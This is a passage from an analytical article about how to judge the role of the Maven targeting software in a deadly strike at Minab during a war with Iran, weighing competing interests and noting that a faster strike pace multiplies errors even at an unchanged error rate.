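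Nearly everyone who speaks about these events has a stake in how they are explained. Iran's government gains from a high death toll, the Pentagon gains from delay, and Palantir wants to sell software. Officials who blame the cuts to civilian-harm teams may be right, but they may also be pursuing a dispute with Hegseth. Survivors and bereaved families usually know what happened on the ground and want someone held accountable, but they can't see the target file.

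Investigators also tend to examine only disasters. Minab drew attention because so many children died in one place. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse, or a wrong nomination that an analyst rejected, would probably never make the news. Without records of both kinds of error, nobody can calculate how often the software or the people were wrong.

Nobody can know how the Iran war would have gone without Maven. A staff working from paper lists might have attacked fewer targets on the first day and not reached the school, or it might have prioritised the Revolutionary Guard's navy and hit the same building. A faster pace alone can increase the number of mistakes. If half a per cent of targets are wrong, a staff that strikes 200 a day makes one mistake a day, and one that strikes 1,000 makes five. Critics could then blame the software for five times as many errors, and its makers could truthfully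 reply that the error rate had not changed.
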